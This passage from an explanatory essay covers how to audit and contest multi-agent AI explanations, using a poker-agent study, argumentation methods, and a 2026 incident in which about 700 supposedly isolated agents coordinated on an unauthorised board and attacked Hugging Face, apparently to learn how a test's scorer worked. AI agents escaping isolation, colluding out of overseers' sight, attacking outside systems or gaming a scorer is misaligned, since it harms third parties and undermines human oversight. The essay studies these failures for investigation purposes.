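The auditor also rejected the reasons for 77% of high-risk actions and 38% of other actions. If this holds outside poker, agents' explanations are worst in complicated, high-stakes situations, when the officer most needs them.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Like human readers, the auditors can't see inside the model, so they test whether the stated reasons fit the evidence, not whether they are faithful. An agent that honestly overrates its hand may appear to be rationalising, and one that writes a sensible reason after choosing for some other reason may pass. The auditors were also less reliable after the flop, so their mistakes could account for part of the rise. The rule-based check flagged all 278 high-risk actions, which suggests that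 it was reacting to the action and not to the explanation. The players were models from 2025, several of them small versions, and stronger ones might explain themselves better.

The results on beliefs are more convincing, because Wang and colleagues changed the beliefs and watched what happened. They took an agent's score *p* for one trait of an opponent and replaced it with

*p*′ = σ( log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) ± 2.5 ),

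where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.92 or 0.08. Everything else in the situation stayed the same. The agent's action changed in 26% of cases for aggressiveness and 27% for willingness to take risks, and nearly 90% of the shifts went in the direction one would expect. Language models can also change their minds when nothing has changed, so the researchers reran the original decisions too. They report that this variation alone does not explain the pattern.

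The profiles therefore influence the agents' decisions, at least sometimes. About three in four decisions stayed the same after a large change to a belief, so when an agent cites an opponent's aggressiveness as its reason, the decision may or may not have depended on that belief. An investigator could test a particular decision by making the same change and checking whether the decision changes.

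The models soon agreed on which opponents were aggressive, since betting is easy to see. They disagreed much more about which were willing to take risks, apparently because they interpreted "risk" differently. This could cause trouble in a team if one agent reports that a route is "low risk" and another interprets the term differently.

TriEx also gives some guidance on how far to trust language models as auditors. Six models each served as the auditor. Depending on the model, they were right 94.8% to 99.9% of the time about whether an agent's profile rated an opponent too high or too low, but they were much less consistent about how far off the rating was. They broadly agreed on which explanations were better, but not on what score each deserved. A fire service that used such an auditor would therefore do better to have it choose which of two explanations fits the log than to have it score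 one out of five.

### Explanations as arguments

All these methods treat an explanation as a report of what happened, which is either accurate or not. Researchers in structured argumentation instead treat it as a set of reasons for and against a conclusion, presented in a form that people can challenge.

In the standard model, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, arguments can attack one another. A simple procedure decides which ones stand:

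1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted one attacks.
3. Ignore the rejected arguments and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose a team of agents concludes that the office block is safe because its robots found no hazard. An objection attacks this argument on the grounds that nobody searched the east stairwell. A reply attacks the objection on the grounds that the drone saw the stairwell through a window. Nothing attacks the reply, so it defeats the objection and the verdict is "safe". The officer can change this result without knowing how a language model works. If she adds that smoke covered the window, this defeats the reply, the objection stands again, and the verdict no longer holds.

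Freedman, Dejl and colleagues applied a version of this to language models in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024). A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then calculates the verdict. In one such formula, a claim that starts at *v*, with support *s* and opposition *a*, ends at

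*v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *a*) if the support is stronger, and *v* − *v*(*a* − *s*) if it is not.

If the claim "the building is safe" starts at 0.5, with support of 0.8 and opposition of 0.6, its final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the software accepts it. If the officer gets the software to raise the strength of the objection about the unsearched stairwell to 1, the score drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the software rejects the claim.

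This suits the EU Court of Justice's view that explanations are for contesting decisions. It also avoids part of the problem with written reasoning, because the formula calculates the verdict directly from the arguments and their strengths. The strengths still come from a language model, though, and nobody knows why it gave the stairwell 0.6, a limit the method shares with reward decomposition.

Argumentation suits verdicts better than long tasks. The officer can argue about whether a building is safe, but she could hardly argue about each of several hundred steps in a log. A list of the best arguments for an action also doesn't show an investigator which agent misread a table. The two kinds of explanation compete mainly when a developer has to choose which to build first. Arguments would be more useful for deciding whether to accept a result, and a causal history would be more useful for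 repairing the team.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

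Records of this kind can show who communicated and who took part, but their motives are harder to establish. According to METR, the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by an attempt to understand how the test's scoring software worked, not by a wish to steal the answers. Messages and written reasoning cannot support a firmer conclusion than that, because written reasoning can omit a motive, just as it can omit the hint that decided a model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

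Messages are in some ways better evidence of an agent's purpose than private reasoning, because other agents act on them. If one agent asks how the scorer works, another sends what it has found, and the first uses it in its next attempt, the exchange is good evidence of what the first agent was trying to do. But agents also read one another's messages, and hundreds of them might state the same purpose because they all picked it up from one early post. In that case, 700 similar statements would not be independent evidence.

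Failure attribution would be difficult in this case. The best method in the LongRCA tests found the exact step in fewer than a quarter of logs averaging 156 steps, and this record has about 450 times as many entries. There may also be no decisive step. For almost any of the 700 agents, the other 699 would probably have carried on without it, so correcting that one agent's behaviour would not have prevented the attack. Investigators might learn more by asking why about 500 agents did not join. If the agents that joined had read a certain message and the others had not, that message would be a possible cause, identified without relying on any agent's stated reasons.

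The timing also shows the risk of relying on transcripts. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which published its own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August, found only on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, even though the agents had been writing to each other throughout. A transcript protects people only if a person or program reads it in time and can tell which of tens of thousands of messages matter.

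That may be getting more difficult. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. If an agent's private reasoning becomes less informative, investigators will have to rely more on its messages, its actions, and experiments like the one at the poker table. Researchers could test METR's reading of the motive by repeating the evaluation in a closed simulation and telling half the agents exactly how the scorer works. If those agents leave the simulated company alone and the others attack it, METR was probably right. If both groups attack it equally often, then whatever the agents wrote, the motive was something else.
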